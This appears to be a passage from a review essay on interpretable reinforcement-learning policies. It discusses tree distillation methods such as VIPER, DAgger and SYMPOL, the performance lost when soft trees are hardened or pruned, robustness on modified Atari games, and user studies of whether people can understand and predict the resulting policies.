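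In the first two tasks, the program and the first network tied perfectly in training and then got opposite results. The figures for both come from an earlier study, which concluded that programs generalize better. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the inputs mattered more. The program could test only the cells next to the robot, which encourages strategies that work in a maze of any size, such as following the right-hand wall. They gave a simple network the same narrow view, plus the robot's last action, because the view alone doesn't show whether the robot is going up or down a staircase. This network did as well as the program on the first two tasks and much better on the next two.

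The two policies tied in training despite a large difference between them, but that difference was not in readability. The network in the last column is still a black box. Anyone who treats good results on large grids as evidence that people can understand a policy would have to treat this network's results the same way.

The researchers found a different cause in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The neural policies had crashed on every new track, while the programs had finished. But the neural policies were also faster on the tracks they trained on, with laps of 54 seconds compared with 61 on the easier one. Rajabpour and colleagues guessed that the programs survived sharp turns because they drove slowly. The reward was

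β × speed along the track − speed across it − speed × distance from the centre line

Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 made the networks more cautious. Their laps on the easier training track now took 77 seconds, and 13 of 30 networks learned to complete it. Of these 13, 76 percent could also finish one new track and 69 percent another. (The low success rate in training matters too, since a designer would have to discard more than half of the networks.)

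Their third test, in which a car has to leave a tight parking space, shows that an average can hide what matters to someone who needs a car that always gets out. When the gap between the parked cars was narrower than in training, the programs got out from 16 percent of starting positions on average and the networks from 18 percent. However, 2 of the 30 programs succeeded from all 100 positions, and none of the 15 networks did.

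Rajabpour and colleagues controlled carefully for inputs and rewards, and they say that the programs are "intuitively" more interpretable than the networks. They may be right, but they didn't test this on anyone.

Agents with high scores on Atari games can also do worse when the games are altered. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered the games by overwriting values in the console's memory. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stops moving after it returns the ball. This should make the game easier, but it lowers the scores of agents that rely on the opponent's position instead of the ball's. Importance maps for these agents highlight the ball and both paddles, so a viewer could easily assume that the agents follow the ball.

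About 130 people each played one of 15 games and then a changed version of it. Their scores rose in 13 of the games. IMPALA, which coped better than the other neural agents, lost more than half its performance when 10 of the 15 games were changed. The SCoBots agents, which use decision trees over named concepts, lost less than 30 percent in nine games but more in the other six. Blüml and colleagues also report that symbolic agents learn the Pong shortcut, so a readable form doesn't prevent this mistake.

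*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can change their rules with a few lines of code. It also makes tests on modified games much quicker. An agent can train for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor, so training time is a poor reason for reporting only the score on the original game. Neural agents trained on 15 standard games usually did worse on the modified versions. However, some of the available changes alter the reward, for instance by penalizing the kangaroo for punching. A lower score after that kind of change is weak evidence of a shortcut, because an agent that had mastered the original game would keep punching too.

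Two other experiments from 2026 are harder to interpret because the agents weren't equally good to begin with. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained two neural networks that differed only in how they received the positions of objects. The first got positions on the screen. The second got positions relative to a central object, usually the player, so its input stayed the same if everything on the screen moved five pixels to the right. The second network lost 4 percent of its score on altered Atari games, while the first lost 30 percent. But the second had also scored about twice as high on the original games (1.10 compared with 0.54, where 1 is human level). Neither network is readable, so the second again shows that an agent can be robust without being understandable.

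*Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) tested agents in Seaquest with objects absent from their training data. Agents that combined neural and symbolic parts generalized better than purely neural ones, but they had also done considerably better on the ordinary game.

These tests still measure performance, only in more situations, but they could help researchers study understanding. A person who understands a Pong agent should be able to predict what it will do when the opponent stands still. Researchers could show people the policy, ask for a prediction and then run the changed game. Unlike questions about ordinary play, this would show whether people had noticed the shortcut.

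### What a match is still worth

Defenders of readable policies can accept this argument and still care about equal performance. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves allow researchers to evaluate a model by its performance alone if earlier experiments with people have shown that this class of model is interpretable. Equal performance then removes the main objection to using the readable model. London opposes simpler models in medicine when they miss more disease, and Lipton warns against giving up predictive power just to satisfy an institution's distrust of new methods. Neither objection applies if the readable model does equally well on everything that matters for its use.

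Equal return can also show that a task doesn't need a complicated policy. If a three-line program earns as much as a large network, a policy that simple is enough to reach that return. There may then be little to understand, which gives the engineer a good reason to try. But even a three-line program can mislead its readers, as ProRL's misnamed measure of machine load did.

Performance does depend on the reader when a person, such as a nurse, can overrule the policy's recommendation. If nurses using a readable policy get better results than nurses using a black box that gives equally good recommendations, the readable form has probably helped them decide. Doshi-Velez and Kim value this kind of evidence most. Equal results between agents acting alone are good news for a designer who wants to use the readable policy, but equal results between the two groups of nurses would suggest that being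 able to read the policy didn't help them.

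## Whether the version people can read is the version that performs

Researchers who report that a readable policy performs as well as a neural network have often used two policies. They train one that learns well, convert it into a simpler one, and show only the simpler one in the paper. If the conversion changes the agent's actions, the reported return may be that of the original policy, which nobody can read. Before testing whether people understand a policy, researchers should therefore check that the reported return was measured on that policy.

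### Copying a network into a tree

The simplest form of distillation is behaviour cloning. Researchers run the trained network for some episodes and record each state and the action the network chose. They then fit a tree to these pairs with a standard algorithm such as CART, which adds one test at a time, choosing the one that best separates the actions.

The recordings contain only states the network visits. A network that drives well stays in the middle of its lane, so the tree gets almost no examples of steering back from the edge. After a small mistake, the tree reaches states it has no examples for, and it will probably make more mistakes there.

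DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, lets the tree drive while the network supplies the answers:

1. Run the network, record its states and actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the network what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier recordings, fit a new tree to the whole collection, and return to step 2.

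In a 2025 comparison of policies, Kohler and colleagues found that DAgger produced clearly better copies than behaviour cloning, on both simple control tasks and simulated robots. But even with better data, a tree performs poorly if it can't approximate its expert well, as *Iterative Bounding MDPs* points out.

DAgger treats every disagreement with the network it copies as equally bad. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes a task where this leads to the wrong choice. An agent starts in the middle of a row of cells. The right end gives a reward of, say, 29.5 and the left end gives nothing, but one cell before the left end there is a downward exit that gives 30. The network goes left and takes the exit. Suppose the copy is so simple that it can only go left everywhere or right everywhere. Counting disagreements would select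 the copy that always goes left, because it disagrees with the network in just one state on its way, but that copy misses the exit and gets nothing. The copy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and gets 29.5.

VIPER, their algorithm, gives each recorded state a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Both quantities come from the network. Suppose it estimates a return of 100 for each of two states. In one, the worst action would still return 98, so the weight is 2. In the other, a pole is about to fall and the worst action would return 5, so the weight is 95. VIPER draws a new training set from the recordings in proportion to these weights, so the second state appears almost 48 times as often as the first. The few tests in a small tree will therefore go to states like the second.

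Weighting states by value has a mathematical basis. The expected sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the states a tree visits, where a is the tree's own action, is exactly the return the tree loses compared with the network. VIPER uses the worst action instead, so that the weights don't depend on the tree it is still building. This can give a state a large weight even when the tree's likely mistakes there are harmless. On a mountain road, for example, turning sharply off the cliff is always the worst action, but a tree is much more likely to confuse "straight on" with "slightly right", which may do no harm.

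On the video game Pong, with seven numbers describing the ball and paddle as input, the weighting made the trees much smaller. Scores run from −21 to 21. VIPER needed 127 nodes (tests and leaves together) to reach 20 and 769 to reach 21, while DAgger needed 3,459 and 7,967. VIPER had less of an advantage in later comparisons on other tasks. With trees limited to eight levels, VIPER scored 480 out of 500 in Cart Pole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, and a method close to plain DAgger scored 476 (Marton, Grams and colleagues, *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, 2024). *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are also larger than they need to be for their performance.

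Bastani and colleagues wanted trees for a computer to verify rather than for a person to read. They distilled a neural network into a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong in which the player only has to keep the ball in play. Both the network and the tree averaged a perfect 250 over 50 episodes. A program that checks logical formulas then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree moves the paddle back and forth and can miss the ball. The network does not make this mistake, so distillation had introduced a fault that the 50 episodes did not reveal.

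The researchers studied the failing case, found a region where the tree's action was clearly bad, and added one test at the top of the tree. The checker then proved that the repaired tree never loses. A person could make this repair because the policy was a small tree, and a similar repair to a network's weights would be hard. But the computer found the fault, which the researchers had not noticed by reading the tree's 31 nodes.

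### Soft trees, and what hardening removes

Differentiable trees are an attempt to avoid the copying. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, train a tree directly for return by making its tests gradual. An ordinary test sends a state down one branch. A soft test sends it down both, in shares that change smoothly:

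share for the "yes" branch = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·x − φ)))

Here β·x is a weighted sum of the features, φ is the threshold, and α sets how abruptly the share changes near that threshold. The tree outputs the average of its leaves, weighted by the share of the state that reaches each one. Since a small change in any weight changes the output only slightly, the tree can learn in small steps, as a neural network does.

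Such a tree is hard to read because every decision uses every feature and every leaf. So after training, the researchers harden it. At each node they keep only the feature with the largest weight, rescale the threshold to fit that feature, and replace the gradual split between branches with a yes-or-no test. Each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

Suppose a node in a spacecraft's policy adds 1.0 times the craft's tilt to 0.9 times its speed of rotation, with a threshold of 0 and α of 4. The "yes" leaf fires a side engine with a probability of 0.9, and the "no" leaf with a probability of 0.1. If the tilt is 0.2 but the craft is already turning back at −0.5, the sum is −0.25 and the "yes" share is 27 percent, so the soft tree fires the engine with a probability of about 32 percent. The hardened node ignores rotation and tests only whether the tilt is above 0, so in this state it always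 fires the engine, even though the craft is already righting itself.

Silva and colleagues tested both versions on four tasks: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander, a small battle in StarCraft II, and a simulation in which two drones track two wildfires. They also tried rule lists, which are trees where every "yes" leads straight to an action, and an ordinary tree that imitates the best agent's recorded actions.

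| Policy | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Wildfire | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| Soft rule list | 500 | 84.5 | −32.3 | 11.3 |
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
| Hardened tree | 499.5 | −88 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Hardened rule list | 414.4 | −78.4 | −39.8 | 0.7 |
| Imitating tree | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

The abstract's claim that the approach equals or outperforms a network on all four tasks is true of the soft trees but not of the hardened trees, which are the ones people can read. In Lunar Lander, hardening lowered the return by 186 points, far more than the difference between the soft tree and the network. In StarCraft II, it lowered the score by about a third.

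The hardened trees did better in Cart Pole and wildfire tracking. The best soft tree for Cart Pole had only two leaves, so hardening changed just one test. The best one for wildfires had 32 leaves, as many as in Lunar Lander, but its hardened version still scored much higher than the network. This may be because the simulated fires always spread from the southeast to the northwest, so the tree needs only a few comparisons. The printed tree compares only distances to the north and west, and never sends a drone south or east. A firefighter who read it would also see that it is useless if the wind turns, which its return does not show.

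The network in this comparison was a weak baseline. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the best networks Silva and colleagues found had no hidden layers, so they were linear rules. They scored 87.7 in Lunar Lander, whereas a network Marton and colleagues later trained scored 241. The soft tree therefore matched a simple model that had not learned the task well. The imitating tree was also weak. The reported sevenfold improvement over it in Cart Pole depends on its score of 66.3, but distilled trees in the later study scored 446 and 476.

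### The Cart Pole questionnaire

Silva and colleagues also asked people to use their policies, which few designers of readable agents had done. In an online questionnaire, 15 participants saw three policies for Cart Pole: a hardened tree, a hardened rule list and a network. They traced each policy to predict the agent's action in five states, then rated how understandable and usable the policy was on a seven-point scale. The researchers also timed them.

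Participants rated both the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them (p < 0.0001 for the overall differences in ratings and times). These are strong results for a study of 15 people, partly because each participant used all three policies.

The questionnaire used a simplified network. The original weights had too many decimals for anyone to work through comfortably, so the researchers replaced them with binary values. This made the network easier to use and the comparison less favourable to the trees. When participants saw the full version afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up. Even the full version had no hidden layers, so the questionnaire compared trees with a simplified linear rule and didn't measure how much harder a deep network would be to use.

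Silva and colleagues used the ratings to judge interpretability and the times to judge efficiency, but neither measures whether the predictions were correct. If a participant misread a tree quickly and found it pleasant, their results would still count in its favour. The task also covers only single decisions, so a participant could get all five right without knowing why the policy keeps the pole up.

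The choice of task also matters. Participants read a hardened tree for Cart Pole, where hardening barely reduces performance, so the readable version of that tree was also the version that performed well. The rule list they read came from the same experiments, where hardened lists averaged 414 out of 500. Nobody read the hardened Lunar Lander tree. Participants might have found it just as easy to trace, even though its policy crashes the lander.

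### Training the hard tree directly

Marton and colleagues designed SYMPOL to remove the performance loss from hardening. Throughout training, it uses an ordinary decision tree in which each test checks one feature and gives a definite yes or no.

Hard tests are difficult to train because a small change to the threshold usually doesn't change the answer. If the threshold for velocity is 0 and the car's velocity is 0.01, raising the threshold to 0.005 has no effect, so the training algorithm gets no information about which way to adjust it. SYMPOL addresses this with a straight-through estimator. The agent acts on the hard answer, but the algorithm uses the slope of the soft curve to calculate its next adjustment. The slope provides a direction, although the adjustment is only approximately right. Throughout training, the agent therefore acts using the same tree that people would read.

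Changing a test at the top of a hard tree can redirect most states at once, which makes training unstable. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between adjustments as training proceeds, up to 128 times as much at the end as at the beginning. A neural network estimates V during training, but the finished agent doesn't use the network.

The researchers trained each kind of policy five times and ran five test episodes after each training:

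| Policy | Cart Pole | Acrobot | Lunar Lander | Pendulum | Average nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | 500 | −80 | −57 | −323 | 50.5 |
| Hardened soft tree | 128 | −205 | −221 | −1,343 | 16.5 |
| Distilled tree, up to 5 levels | 446 | −97 | −197 | −1,251 | 60.3 |
| Distilled tree, up to 8 levels | 476 | −75 | −150 | −854 | 291.6 |
| Neural network | 500 | −72 | 241 | −191 | (not a tree) |

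(Acrobot and Pendulum are tasks about swinging up a jointed arm and a pendulum. The averages for nodes also include a version of MountainCar in which the agent chooses how hard to push.)

The losses from conversion are easiest to see in Pendulum. The soft tree's return fell from −295 in evaluations during training to −1,343 after hardening. Distilling the network into a tree of up to five levels lowered the return from −169 to −1,251. SYMPOL needed no conversion, so its change from −305 to −323 comes from using different episodes.

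This answers the objection that people might be reading the wrong policy, but the gap to the network in Lunar Lander is still almost 300 points. Hardening a policy and restricting it to a small tree from the start each reduce performance, and SYMPOL removes only the loss from hardening. Even the soft tree reached only −124 here, compared with 97.9 in Silva and colleagues' experiments, so results for the same kind of model can differ by more than 200 points between research groups. Trees may also be badly suited to the task. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which reports the same experiments, notes that trees work best where features are categories, such as "wall" or "lava". The features in Lunar Lander are positions and speeds.

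The paper's example of what a reader can gain is DistShift, a grid world that is one of these tasks with categories. The agent has to reach a goal in the top right corner without stepping into lava. SYMPOL solved it about as well as a network did, with a return of 0.939 to the network's 0.951. But the tree that Marton and colleagues print contains no test for the goal. The agent avoids the lava and follows the wall on its left, which leads to the goal in this layout. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they trained it on random layouts, the new tree did test for the goal.

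Neural agents also failed on the altered layouts, and their returns on the original layout did not indicate that they would. This is therefore a good example of a policy that matched a network on return and let people see a mistake that return did not show. But it is only one case, and the people reading the policy were SYMPOL's designers, using an environment that other researchers had built to provoke this kind of mistake. A reader who wasn't expecting it might have found the policy's tests for lava and walls sensible.

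### Forty thousand distilled policies

Kohler and colleagues distilled trained networks from a public collection into roughly 40,000 policies, rather than relying on one tree per task. The policies were linear rules, ordinary and oblique trees with 4 to 128 nodes, and small networks with up to 16 units per layer. About 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots, and 400 for Atari games with named objects as input.

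Simulatability was measured with two proxies, the time a computer takes to choose one action and the size of the whole policy in bytes. The policies were not tested on people.

Software can distort both. Ordinary libraries take about the same time to run policies of one kind, whatever their size, because most of that time is overhead. The researchers therefore "unfolded" every policy into a plain Python program that carries out one operation after another, without loops or hidden calculations. Larger policies then took longer to run, as they should.

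The two proxies can rank the same two models differently. Lunar Lander has eight input features and four actions. A full tree with six levels of tests needs six comparisons per decision, but it has 63 tests and 64 leaves in total. A network with two hidden layers of four units each needs 64 multiplications per decision, but contains only 76 numbers. The tree is therefore much faster to follow but longer to print than the network.

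In the measurements too, trees scored as more interpretable by running time and networks sometimes did by size. No single kind of policy offered the best balance of return and interpretability in every task. A small network did so in LunarLander, whichever proxy the researchers used, and a tree did so in Pong. Simplifying policies lowered the return in LunarLander only once they became very simple, and in Pong the more complex policies failed to solve the game at all. This supports Rudin's view that readable models need not perform worse, and it goes beyond the theorem about mazes because nobody chose these tasks to suit trees.

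The distilled policies almost always matched their networks on simple control tasks, but on average they fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. None of them solved Seaquest, in which the state has 180 numbers. Of the task properties the researchers examined, the number of features in the state was by far the most useful for predicting how simple a good policy could be. A readable policy for Seaquest may still exist, since the largest trees had only 128 nodes and the researchers made few attempts.

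It is less certain how well the proxies track human effort. Kohler and colleagues point out that their results agree with earlier studies in which people found trees easier than equations. That agreement supports running time as a proxy, but it can't equally support size in bytes, which sometimes ranks the same models in the opposite order. For size, they rely on Lipton's argument about deep trees. Both proxies also miss things that matter to people. A computer compares two numbers about as fast as it multiplies them, but a person finds it much harder to calculate 0.969 × −0.47 than to decide whether −0.47 is below zero. Giving a variable a clearer name, such as "position" instead of "s[0]", makes a program longer and therefore less interpretable when measured by size.

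### Cutting large trees down

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start from the other end. They let distilled trees grow to as many as 1,024 leaves and then remove as much as they can. These are some of their results before pruning, with the spread between episodes:

| Task | Neural network | Tree with up to 1,024 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
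| LunarLander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| LunarLander, continuous engines | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| Swimmer (robot) | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker2d (robot) | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

In HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the tree reached only 56 percent of the network's return. In LunarLander, it scored 233, while the network it had copied scored 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network was overfitted and that the simpler copy generalized better. Alternatively, the network may have sometimes picked less probable actions at random during the test, while the tree always took the action it had seen most often. Ringer and Tokic tested neither explanation. A score of 149 is poor for a network in this game, and Marton and colleagues' network reached 241, slightly more than the tree.

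HalfCheetah also shows how much a tree's chance of matching its network depends on how good that network is. Bastani and colleagues had distilled a tree for the same robot that scored 4,014, close to its network's 4,189. Ringer and Tokic's tree scored about 1,000 points more with far fewer nodes, but it counts as a failure because it copied a much better network.

To prune a tree, their best method runs it and counts how often each node is visited. It removes a batch of the least visited nodes and runs the tree again. If the return has fallen too far, it puts the batch back and tries each half separately. After every successful cut, it merges neighbouring leaves that choose the same action, which changes nothing about the behaviour. These are some of the steps for LunarLander with continuous engines, where 200 counts as solving the task:

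| Leaves | Average return | Spread between episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 117 | 149.0 | 162.1 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves still solves the task by this standard, and a person could read it in a few minutes. As the tree shrinks, the return drops to about 140 or 150 at around 120 leaves and then recovers, though with spreads this large, part of that movement may be chance. If each average came from 100 episodes, the difference of 30 between the largest tree and the one with 32 leaves would be about 2.3 standard errors and probably real. With 10 episodes, it would be 0.7 standard errors, too small to show whether pruning lowered the return.

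The method also uses these noisy averages to decide which cuts to keep, so a tree that scored well by chance is more likely to survive. Kohler and colleagues guarded against this by rerunning their best policies for 100 new episodes after selecting them.

Pruning by visits has a more serious weakness where safety matters. Ringer and Tokic check the return after each cut because they know a rarely visited node can be crucial. But test episodes can miss a rare hazard, such as the one that requires the driving policy to brake in 1 episode out of 1,000. The node that makes it brake would be among the least visited in the tree, and removing it would usually leave the measured return unchanged. The pruned tree would be easier to read, but it would no longer contain the condition for braking, which an inspector most needs to see.

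Ringer and Tokic use the number of leaves as their only measure of interpretability and didn't test any trees with people. They acknowledge that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to read than a smaller one without them.

In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard studied a different kind of copy, a tree that imitates the network's Q values and has a linear formula in each leaf. They pruned it by removing groups of leaves that predicted new data worse than the node above them. On CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot, pruning brought the copy's values closer to the network's or made little difference, but its effect on return was mixed or negligible, so closer values again did not reliably mean better play. They also trained pairs of networks to the same target score and found that the copy usually played better when its network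 was more robust to noise. Two networks with equal return can therefore differ in how well their readable copies perform.

### Why a match can point to a large tree

In these studies, larger trees usually match performance more often. In Pong, the smallest VIPER tree to reach a score of 0 had 31 nodes, and a perfect score required 769 nodes. In Marton and colleagues' experiments, allowing eight levels instead of five improved the distilled trees' performance in Cart Pole, Acrobot, Lunar Lander and Pendulum, but made the trees almost five times as large on average. In Ringer and Tokic's experiments, pruning the trees lowers returns, with a few exceptions.

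If larger trees match the network more often, then a match is not evidence that a tree is small enough to read, and it may even be weak evidence that the tree is too large. None of these papers draws this inference, but their results together support it. Suppose that half of the trees researchers try are small and half are large, and that 20 percent of the small ones and 80 percent of the large ones match the network. Then 80 percent of the matching trees are large, compared with 50 percent of all the trees tried.

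These trees are much larger than what people read. At ten seconds per test, a person could follow one decision through the perfect Pong tree in under three minutes, since no path had more than 16 tests. But reading all 384 of its tests once would take about an hour, and reading all the tests in Bastani and colleagues' HalfCheetah tree would take over 13 hours.

A tree can also be larger than the task requires. Ringer and Tokic note that their CartPole trees grew much larger than necessary whenever the settings allowed it. Their MountainCar trees had up to 340 leaves, while SYMPOL's tree for the continuous version has about 23 nodes, and its main rule is to push the car in the direction it is already moving. A distilled tree copies every small irregularity in the network's behaviour, whether or not it contributes to the return.

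The size at which a tree stops matching the black-box model's performance is more informative than a single match. A designer can find it by distilling or training trees of several sizes and reporting each one's return on fresh episodes, along with the spread. If a tree with 30 leaves matches, it makes sense to show it to people. If only a tree with 1,000 leaves does, readers will probably get either a smaller tree that performs worse or a few branches of one that nobody will read in full.

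## Whether people understand structured policies better

Once designers have a small tree that earns as much as a network, they can show it to people and find out how well they understand it. The result depends on what the researchers ask people to do. Studies have measured four different things:

- whether people can predict the agent's next action
- whether they can say why the agent chose it, or what would have changed its choice
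- whether they notice a fault in the policy
- how much they like or trust the agent

A high trust rating is not evidence that someone understands a policy. Anyone can trace the tests in SYMPOL's tree for the grid world with lava and predict the agent's next move, but it takes more thought to notice that none of the tests involves the goal. Someone who can predict the moves but misses this flaw may trust the agent completely, when noticing it should lower their trust.

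### Hiding and showing the same model

The best-known experiments on this subject use predictive models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some participants could see the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. About 3,800 people took part across several experiments.

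The visible and hidden versions were the same model, so they performed identically, which a tree and a network almost never do. This exact match makes the design a clean test of what people gain from seeing inside a model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its outputs, but they were no more likely to follow it when doing so would have improved their own estimates. People who could see a model's weights were also worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, such as overpricing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the weights caused information overload, which made people less likely to notice that an apartment was unusual.

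In this experiment, seeing inside the model helped participants with prediction but made them worse at detecting faults. This gives reason to doubt that a person reading a small tree will spot a missing test for a hazard. However, the hidden model was linear rather than neural, and participants judged one apartment after another instead of inspecting the model at length. A safety engineer who spends a week looking for faults in a policy might do much better.

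### One driving policy in four formats

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, compared several ways of presenting a policy to people. The policy drives a simulated car on a three-lane highway and is a full decision tree with three levels, so it has seven tests. The researchers presented it in four formats:

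- a tree diagram
- a paragraph that a template generated from the tree
- a simplified, indented version of that text
- a short program of if-else statements

The researchers recruited 231 participants online and showed each of them one format. All four formats give the same action in every state, so their return and values are also identical. Any difference in how well people predicted what the car would do must come from the format or from chance.

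Participants watched a one-minute video of the car, then saw four eight-second clips and chose what the car would do next from five options, such as moving right and speeding up, or keeping its speed and crashing into the car ahead. Afterwards they did the same tasks again with the explanation in front of them. Driving suits this test because people already have firm ideas about how a car should behave, so participants who relied only on common sense would be wrong whenever this car did something a sensible driver wouldn't.

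The main score takes confidence into account. Each answer counts as +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, multiplied by the participant's confidence, which ranges from 0.2 to 1:

score = sum of (confidence × correctness) with the explanation − the same sum without it

Suppose someone at first gets two of the four clips right and two wrong, with a confidence of 0.6 on all four, so the first sum is 0. With the explanation, they get three right at a confidence of 0.8 and one wrong at 0.4, so the second sum is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2, and their score is 2.

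The tree helped people most. With it, they made an estimated 1.26 more correct predictions than with the simplified text and 1.14 more than with the template text. On the score that includes confidence, they scored 2.5 higher with the tree and 1.4 higher with the program than with the simplified text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than both the tree and the program, so a designer relying only on those ratings would have chosen a less helpful format.

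The evidence that the tree helped participants make correct predictions is stronger than the evidence that they preferred the simplified text. The tree's lead over the simplified text in correct predictions is about 3.4 standard errors, while the simplified text's lead in perceived usefulness is about 2.3. Four formats and five kinds of rating allow 30 pairwise comparisons, and one or two of those would look significant by chance, although the researchers reduced this risk by testing for an overall difference before comparing pairs. The preference for text also did not clearly extend to ease of use. Participants rated the tree and both texts easier to use than the program, and Tambwekar and Gombolay report no significant difference among those three.

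With about 58 people per format, the study was large enough to detect a difference of roughly half a question, assuming people's results typically vary by about one question. It provided much weaker evidence about how the best format depends on the reader. The less computer-science experience participants had, the better the simplified text worked for prediction compared with the tree and the program. But only 46 people reported any such experience, about a dozen per format. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task.

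None of the formats had a significant effect on trust, but the introductory video affected how people felt about the agent. Some participants saw an episode in which the car reached a finish line and others saw one in which it crashed, although the same policy drove the car in both. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude towards the agent but were no worse at predicting its actions.

The experiment provides little evidence about a tree and a network that perform equally well, because it included no network. The policy came from a collection of 200 that people had specified for an earlier study, so there was no black-box policy whose return it could match. Participants also did the prediction tasks twice, and some of their improvement may come from practice. Practice affects all four formats equally, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them, but it makes the benefit of having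 any explanation hard to measure.

Designers who choose the format people like may have to accept worse predictions. According to Tambwekar and Gombolay, Silva and colleagues later tested an assistant that adapts its explanations to each user. Users wrongly followed its advice significantly less often when it balanced their preferences against what helped them than when it considered only their preferences.

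### Reading a policy while working with it

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja and colleagues (2021) studied people who had to read an agent's policy, in the form of a decision tree, while working with the agent in Minecraft. In the first experiment, explanations improved participants' awareness of what the agent was doing. In the second, the researchers measured how well the team performed.

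The effect on the team depended on the person's expertise. Novices benefited from the added awareness, but taking in the explanation also took effort. Experts did worse with the explanations than without them. Paleja and colleagues conclude that for experts, the effort of paying attention outweighed the benefit of what they learned. Tambwekar and Gombolay cite a later study in which more explainable methods seemed to disrupt neurologists' decisions.

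Team performance depends partly on the reader, but it can fall even when understanding improves. An expert may learn exactly what the agent will do next but spend more time reading than that knowledge saves. Letting people study the tree before the job starts would remove most of this delay and might change the result. A safety engineer usually reads a policy in advance, but a nurse at the bedside may not be able to.

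### What ReShap's copies matched

Qian and colleagues tried to show both that readable copies of trained networks perform as well as the originals and that people understand them. They trained networks with three standard algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C) on the Atari games MsPacman and RoadRunner and on LunarLander. They ran each network for 1,000 episodes and recorded every state with the action taken. They then used behaviour cloning to fit three kinds of readable copy to these records.

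One copy is a decision tree. Another is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum for each action and turns the sums into probabilities. The third is a linear regression, which computes a single weighted sum and rounds it to the nearest action number. The table gives each copy's return as a percentage of the network's:

| Game and network | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
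|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

The linear regression is the easiest of the three to work through by hand, since it needs only one sum, but it performs worst. It treats action numbers as quantities, although they are only labels. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. If the evidence for left and right is evenly balanced, the sum may come out near 2, and the craft fires the main engine. A person could predict this policy's actions perfectly even when they lead to a crash.

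Percentages are a poor way to report returns in LunarLander, because returns there can be close to zero or negative. Suppose a network averages 20, and solving the task takes 200. A copy at 198 percent then averages about 40, and a copy at −1,471 percent averages about −294. Neither copy lands reliably, although the first appears to be twice as good as the network. The two Atari games give stronger evidence that the copies match the network's performance, at least for the trees.

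Again, higher action agreement does not mean higher return. For the DQN network in LunarLander, the tree agrees with the network in 78 percent of states and the logistic regression agrees in 73 percent, yet the logistic regression earns more than four times the tree's return. An earlier version of this work, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026), reports a RoadRunner tree that did better than its network while agreeing with it in only 54.7 percent of states. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and agreement as a secondary check.

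### An agent that never changes its action

The table leaves out A2C in the two Atari games because those networks took a single action throughout their recorded play. In MsPacman, the network chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states. The distilled tree is one leaf that says "action 8", and the linear regression is the constant 8. (The researchers couldn't fit a logistic regression, which needs at least two different actions.)

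The one-leaf tree would score perfectly on return, action agreement, size and ease of prediction, but it shows only that the network's actions did not depend on what was on the screen during these episodes. Qian and colleagues rightly say that this group cannot show which kind of copy is best.

People can still learn something about the network from the leaf. A low return has many possible causes, but a person who sees the leaf knows at once that this agent isn't steering. The example also shows why trust is a poor measure of understanding, since anyone who understood this agent should give it the lowest possible trust rating.

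### Tracing features that have no names

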